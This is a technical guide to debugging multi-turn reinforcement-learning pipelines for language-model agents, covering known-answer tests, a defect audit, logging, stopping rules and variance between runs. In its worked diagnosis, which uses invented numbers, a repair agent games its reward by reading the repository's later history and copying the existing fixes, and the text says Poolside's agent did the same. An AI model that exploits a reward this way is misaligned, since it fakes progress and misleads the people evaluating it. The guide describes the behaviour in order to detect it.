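A known-answer test gives the training software a task whose correct result can be calculated by arithmetic. The five tests below come from the formulas for the advantage and the importance ratio rather than from experiments, so they work with any model.

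| Test | Correct result | A fault it exposes | A fault it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy task in which only turn 1 matters | Positive average advantage for the right first turn, about zero for later choices | A reward that never reaches early turns | A final turn missing from the training data |
| Same reward for every episode | No reward-driven update | A length bonus that someone forgot | A wrong loss mask |
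| Rewards shuffled within each group | No rise in held-out scores | A gain that comes from formatting alone | A trainer that learns nothing |
| Learning rate of zero | Importance ratio of 1 in every update | A temperature applied to only one set of probabilities | New weights that never reach the sampler |
| One-turn episode | Same loss and gradient as the single-turn code | Extra template tokens | A bug that both programs share |

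In the toy task, the agent writes A or B in turn 1 and X or Y in each later turn. An episode earns a reward of 1 if it began with A and 0 otherwise. If the model starts by choosing both letters equally often in each turn, GRPO with groups of eight should give A an average advantage of about +0.9 and B about −0.9. X gets a positive advantage in episodes that began with A and a negative one in the others, so over 512 episodes its average in turn 2 should be within about 0.12 of zero. After a short training run, nearly every episode should begin with A. If the software attaches the reward only to the last turn, the agent will keep choosing A about half the time.

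The episodes should vary in length so that the toy task also detects the error of averaging over samples instead of episodes. Putting a long block of tool output after turn 1 shows whether discounting is wrongly applied at observation tokens. A second version, in which only the last turn matters, detects software that drops the end of an episode.

The constant-reward test gives every rollout the same reward, so GRPO's advantages should all be zero and the weights shouldn't change if the team switches off the KL penalty, the entropy bonus and weight decay. The team should also start with a fresh optimiser, because Adam's momentum from earlier gradients can keep moving the weights. A constant of 0.7 is better than 1 because it can expose a rounding problem. Binary numbers can't represent 0.7 exactly, so the computed mean can be off in the last digit, and dividing that error by an equally tiny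 standard deviation can produce a sizeable advantage. With PPO, the correct update isn't zero until the critic has learned to predict the constant. The test can't detect errors in the mask or the importance ratio, since both multiply an advantage of zero.

Shuffling the rewards 1, 1, 0, 0 among the four repair episodes gives each episode an advantage of +1 or −1 with equal probability, whatever the agent did. If held-out scores still rise, the cause must be something other than the shuffled reward, such as a format bonus that the software adds after the shuffle or an evaluation that gets easier because a cache keeps earlier results. Deliberately leaving the format score in place measures how much of a gain comes from formatting alone. The test should use one update per batch, because with several updates PPO's clipping treats likely and unlikely tokens differently. For example, a token with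 a probability of 0.9 can't reach a ratio above 1.11, so an upper limit of 1.2 never affects it. The result is informative only if scores rise in a comparison run with the true rewards.

With a learning rate of zero, the trainer's old and new probabilities for each token must match, even in the fourth update on the same batch. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the model during training, can make them differ. The ratio of the trainer's probabilities to those recorded by the sampler may differ slightly from 1, but it shouldn't drift.

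The frozen run also shows how much the reward curve moves without any learning. With 64 tasks, eight episodes each and a success rate of 20%, the standard deviation between steps is 1.8 percentage points if all tasks are equally hard, and 5 points if the agent always solves some tasks and never solves the others.

The zero-learning-rate test can't detect a sampler that never receives new weights, because the weights don't change during the test. Verma lists such a fault in TRL. The sampling engine shared a GPU with the trainer, released its memory during each training step, and did not receive the updated weights afterwards. The reward never moved, and the software gave no warning. To catch this, a team can make one large update and check that the sampler's probabilities change along with the trainer's.

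The one-turn test runs the same prompt and sampled tokens through the multi-turn and single-turn code and compares the token IDs, mask, advantages, loss and gradient. It can't detect faults that first appear at turn 2, such as including a tool reply in the loss. It also passes if both programs call the same faulty function. The TRL fault that Bajaj describes could go undetected for this reason, so at least one test case needs an expected result calculated by hand.

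The prefix test, the mask assertions and the question-blind agent from earlier sections also belong at this stage.

### An audit that found 23 defects

Known-answer tests mostly examine the trainer. When Yu and colleagues audited the training pipeline for their database-search agent, they found 23 silent defects: three in evaluation, eight in the data and 12 in the rollout and trainer settings. Nearly half, those in evaluation and the data, would have remained even with a perfect trainer. The training jobs finished with the status "Succeeded", and the mean reward, KL divergence and gradient size looked normal.

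The paper names 11 of the 23. The last column gives the likely effect of each.

| Area | Defect | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Random instead of greedy decoding | Scores vary between evaluations |
| Evaluation | Different tokenizer class after reloading a checkpoint | The model reads different tokens from those in training |
| Evaluation | Slightly different prompt templates in training and evaluation | The score reflects unfamiliar input |
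| Data | Evaluation questions among the first training examples | Inflated scores |
| Data | Test questions in a downloaded training set | Inflated scores |
| Data | Looser standard for example episodes than for the reward | The model learns habits that later earn nothing |
| Data | Example turns without reasoning | The model learns to skip reasoning |
| Rollout and trainer | Search limit tied to the length limit for a turn | Longer reasoning leaves fewer searches |
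| Rollout and trainer | Tool replies included in the loss | The model learns to write tool replies |
| Rollout and trainer | Missing stop strings | The model keeps writing after its action |
| Rollout and trainer | Tool replies cut off mid-row | The trainer processes incomplete facts |

A stop string tells the sampling engine to end the turn when specified text appears, such as the marker that closes a search. Without these strings, 91% of the decoding was wasted, so the engine generated about 11 tokens for every useful one. A turn that should have ended after 184 tokens might have run to the limit of 2,048. If the software discards the extra text, the fault wastes only time. If it keeps the text, the agent also trains on whatever it wrote after the search, which may include an invented database reply. The paper doesn't report which happened.

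Yu and colleagues say they found the defects by systematically auditing episodes turn by turn, but they don't describe the procedure or say how many episodes they read. For each turn, a reader would need to see the exact text the model received, everything it wrote, the action the parser extracted, the tool's reply and the loss mask side by side. Missing stop strings appear as text after the end of the search, and a truncated reply ends halfway through a row. If a reply is unmasked, its loss mask has ones where it should have zeros. Since faulty settings usually affect every episode, or every long one, reading 10 or 20 episodes of different lengths can expose them.

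Leaked test questions look like any other question, so reading episodes won't reveal them. Yu and colleagues found five by tracing where the data came from, and three still carried the identifiers of a test set. The five could have raised the combined score on the 5,156 test questions by at most 0.1 points, and the team removed them. The team also evaluated the agent on the same official test questions every 50 steps during training, which is a larger concern. If those scores influenced any choice of settings, the final results are somewhat optimistic.

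The audit doesn't report scores before and after each repair, so it can't show which defects matter most. It is still good evidence that one pipeline can contain many silent defects.

### What to record for each turn

An average over whole episodes can stay within its normal range while one turn goes wrong. Suppose a length limit cuts off turn 3 in 20% of the repair agent's episodes. The average number of trained tokens per episode falls from 300 to 260, but shorter edits by the agent could also cause that drop. Counting trained tokens by turn shows that turn 3 contributes none in 20% of episodes.

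Averages can also combine changes that have different causes. In the run by Yu and colleagues with the adaptive schedule, reasoning grew from about 2,600 to 7,400 tokens per episode, while searches rose from 4.6 to 8.3. If the final answer counts as a turn, reasoning per turn grew from roughly 460 to 800 tokens, so longer turns and additional turns contributed about equally to the increase. An agent that searched no more than before but wrote nearly three times as much per turn could have produced the same total.

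Accuracy can also stay steady while behaviour changes. Bajaj cites a study by Pandey in which accuracy remained between 0.86 and 0.88 over five evaluations while output diversity fell by a factor of 6.5.

A useful log for each turn contains:

- the number of tokens the model wrote, the number that count in the loss, and whether the turn reached its length limit
- the advantage and the entropy
- the largest gaps between sampler and trainer probabilities, as well as the average
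- the tool's error code, if any
- the version of the weights that wrote the turn

The log for each episode should include the task, each part of the reward separately and the reason the episode ended. It should also show whether the correctness rewards differed within each group. Yu and colleagues' environment uses seven fixed error codes, so errors are easy to count by turn. It also gives an agent that has used all its searches one more turn to answer, so the log can separate agents that ran out of searches from agents that failed to answer.

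Plots of averages by turn number can be misleading. Only long episodes reach turn 30, so the average there can change because different tasks now take 30 turns, even if the agent behaves as before on each task.

A reward curve that leaves out tied groups can make a successful run look like a failure. *Multi-Turn RL for Code Debugging* (2026), one engineer's account, describes training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to repair programs in a small invented language. GRPO raised the model's success rate on simple held-out bugs from 50.5% with the best prompt to 78.8%. During training, however, the reported reward was noisy and showed no upward trend, and the loss rose. About half the groups tied, and the software removed them before computing the reported reward.

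### When to stop a run

Verma monitors five signals during a run: entropy, the mean and spread of the reward, the KL divergence from the starting model, the size of the gradient, and the rate of format errors. Verma suggests several warning thresholds, including entropy below 0.10 for about ten steps and KL divergence above 0.5. Low entropy can mean that the agent's greater certainty is justified, so Verma's rule combines signals instead of stopping a run on low entropy alone.

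| Signals | Action |
|---|---|
| Low entropy, but rewards still vary and held-out scores are rising | Warn and save a checkpoint |
| Low entropy, little spread in rewards, and held-out scores flat or falling | Stop |
| Sudden rise in KL divergence and falling held-out scores | Stop or return to an earlier checkpoint |
| Invalid numbers, exploding importance ratios, or format errors only in evaluation | Stop immediately |

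The code-debugging run supports this caution. Its entropy fell from 0.21 to 0.12, close to Verma's warning line, while held-out accuracy rose.

*SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) uses entropy alone to flag a collapse, checking whether entropy at step 150 has fallen below half its level at step 10. Ending a flagged run at step 150 instead of step 400 saves 62.5% of the compute. But a rule that ended every run whose entropy had halved would nearly have ended the successful code-debugging run, where entropy fell to 57% of its initial value. The paper claims only that models with lower entropy before reinforcement learning do worse in it, not that its thresholds apply to other models.

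Verma's sample code for the joint rule averages entropy over three steps and reward spread over ten, but uses only the latest change in the held-out score. This makes the held-out condition too easy to meet. If an agent's true success rate rises from 50% to 52% between two independent evaluations of 200 attempts each, the measured change is zero or negative about a third of the time. A trend over several evaluations would be more reliable. The code also leaves out the KL condition in the table.

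If rewards vary little because the agent has mastered its training tasks, stopping the run still makes sense, but the remedy is to give it harder tasks rather than change the algorithm.

The amount of warning these signals give is uncertain. Verma says they usually move 30 to 100 steps before the reward curve visibly breaks, but in RAGEN's Sokoban experiment the spread and the reward fell together. Verma also says late collapse follows about 80 stable steps, but the example run collapsed around steps 18 to 22. A team should probably set its thresholds from one of its own healthy runs.

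Even a well-tuned rule of this kind detects collapse but not a reward that reinforces the wrong behaviour. An agent that copies stored fixes can have healthy entropy and varied rewards, so nothing in the table would stop its training.

### From symptom to cause

When a run gives poor results, Verma recommends checking six things before blaming the algorithm: the data, the reward, the evaluation, the connections between programs, the hardware and the settings. Most symptoms could come from several of these, so the team needs a test whose result depends on which one is the cause.

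| Symptom | Candidate causes | Test that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Reward rises, held-out success is flat | Reward leakage; memorised tasks; a different template or decoding method in evaluation | Run one checkpoint on both sets of tasks in both environments, with one evaluation program |
| Reward is flat, held-out success rises | Tied groups removed before logging; harder tasks over time | Average the reward over all episodes on a fixed set of tasks |
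| Reward is always zero | A scorer that rejects correct answers; tasks beyond the agent's ability | Score the reference solutions |
| Reward is flat but above zero | Old weights in the sampler; tied groups; reward missing from early turns | Compare sampler and trainer after an update, count tied groups, and run the toy task |
| Format errors occur only in evaluation | Different templates; different parsers | Compare the token IDs of one prompt, then parse the same output with both programs |
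| All attempts in a group are identical | A sampling temperature of zero; a collapsed policy | Sample from the starting model with the same settings |
| Turns get longer, success doesn't improve | Missing stop strings; loss averaging that favours long turns | Count the tokens after the first complete action |
| Training collapses after steady progress | Differences between engines; a learning rate that stays too high | Restart twice from the last good checkpoint, once with matched engines and once with a lower rate |
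| The same checkpoint gets different scores | Random decoding; a changed tokenizer | Repeat the evaluation with greedy decoding and compare token IDs |

Several rows correspond to faults that Verma reports. In one set-up, vLLM silently set the temperature to zero for single-sample requests, so the agent stopped exploring. When a reward function returns nothing, the missing result can count as a score of zero. Mathematical scorers can reject a correct answer because it is written as a fraction instead of a decimal.

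Symptoms can be misleading. Verma once traced invalid numbers that looked like a precision problem to a bug in the data and mask. The measurement itself sometimes needs checking too. In another case, computing a near-zero KL divergence with 32-bit instead of 64-bit numbers changed the decision on whether a set-up was safe to use.

### A worked diagnosis

Suppose the repair agent's training reward climbs from 0.21 to 0.62 in 200 steps, while its success on 200 held-out tasks rises only from 21% to 22%. (These numbers and those that follow are invented.) The standard error on 200 tasks is about 3 points, so chance can't explain the gap. Entropy, reward spread and gradients look normal.

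The team first recomputes the training reward over all episodes, including those in tied groups, and finds the same rise. It then evaluates the last checkpoint using the same program, prompts, decoding settings and turn limit throughout. It varies only the tasks and how the software builds the agent's copy of the repository.

| Tasks | Training build | Evaluation build |
|---|---|---|
| Training tasks | 61% | 24% |
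| Held-out tasks | 58% | 22% |

Success depends on the build and hardly at all on the tasks. If the agent had memorised its training tasks, success would be high in the top row and low in the bottom row. If the original evaluation had used a faulty template, all four results would now be about the same.

The team compares the builds and finds that the training build still contains the repository's later history, including the fixes. In 29 of 40 successful episodes from that build, the agent ran a command that displays later changes. This suggests that the agent copied the fixes, but it could have looked at the history and still worked out the repairs itself. The team therefore deletes only the history and reruns the same checkpoint on the training tasks. Success falls from 61% to 23%. The reference fixes still pass their tests, so the deletion hasn't broken the build, and the stored history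 must account for most of the gap.

The next training run should start from the original model, because the last checkpoint has learned to search for existing fixes and might find them somewhere else, as Poolside's agent did. In the new run, the reward reaches only 0.34, lower than before, but the success rate on held-out bugs rises to 31%.

If the evaluation build had contained the same history, held-out success would have risen with the reward, so the team would have seen no symptom.

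### One change at a time

The decisive step in the example was to change one thing and keep the rest fixed. Verma recommends doing the same in training runs and keeps a written record of each failure. The record includes what changed since the previous run, which signal moved first and at what training step, the suspected and actual causes, the fix, and an automatic check that would catch the fault next time.

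Verma's software-repair runs show how hard it is to change one thing at a time. In the first, the entropy of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 0.42 to 0.03 within 30 steps. The second run added both a new clipping rule and a small KL penalty, and the collapse disappeared. Verma acknowledges that this bundle of fixes was not a controlled experiment. Later, a run with a constant learning rate collapsed. The next run lowered the rate, made it decline over time, and strengthened both the clipping rule and the KL penalty. Verma credits the declining rate with preventing another collapse, but comparing the two runs can't separate its effect from those of the other changes.

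Changing several settings at once is a reasonable way to rescue an expensive run, but finding out which changes mattered takes further runs, each with one change removed.

Comparing two runs also requires knowing that everything else stayed the same. Verma attaches a file to every checkpoint and reported number, which lists:

- the exact revision of the model and the versions of the training, sampling and GPU software
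- a hash (a short fingerprint of a file or text) of the tokenizer and of the rendered chat template
- the algorithm, the loss-averaging method, and whether the advantage calculation divides by the standard deviation
- the random seeds, a hash of the evaluation program and the raw results

The hash has to come from the *rendered* template, because the same template file can produce different text with different options. A hash shows that something changed but not what, so one rendered conversation is worth saving as well.

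The record should describe the programs that actually ran. Verma warns that worker processes may not inherit settings from the terminal where someone tested them, and that a machine can load an old copy of the weights from the wrong path. Each worker should therefore report its own versions, settings and weight hash when it starts. *Multi-Turn RL for Code Debugging* packages the whole training set-up in one container image, so others can run the same software much more easily.

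### Variation between runs

Two runs with identical settings can finish with different scores because they sample different episodes. If final scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, two such runs will differ by at least 2 points almost half the time. A 2-point gain in a single pair of runs is therefore weak evidence that a change helped.

Verma asks for at least three seeds per setting but says three are not enough to establish a gain of 2 or 3 points. With the same standard deviation, three seeds per setting give a 95% interval of about ±4.5 points around the difference, so a gain of that size could be noise. Detecting a true gain of 3 points 80% of the time takes about eight seeds per setting.

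More seeds don't make up for a small test set if every run uses the same few tasks. Verma describes a ranking that changed order when the test set grew from 36 samples to 500. At a success rate of 50%, the standard error of one score is 8.3 percentage points with 36 samples and 2.2 with 500. Choosing the best of several checkpoints by their test scores also introduces bias. The code-debugging account avoids this by selecting checkpoints on one set of tasks and running the final test once on another.

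Few of the sources on diagnosis meet these standards. Yu and colleagues state that they trained each variant once. The code-debugging account covers one model and reports no repeated runs, and Verma's thresholds come mostly from Verma's own experiments on one or a few GPUs. A single careful account is enough to show that a fault can happen, but it is much weaker evidence of how often the fault occurs, how serious it is or where to set a warning threshold.

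Most teams lack the budget for eight full runs per setting, but they can repeat the unchanged baseline two or three times, preferably on a smaller model or a shorter version of the task, to estimate roughly how much scores vary before they interpret any improvement. One repeat should use the same seed as the first run. If its score still differs, some of the variation comes from the software or hardware, and fixing the seed won't make a comparison exact.
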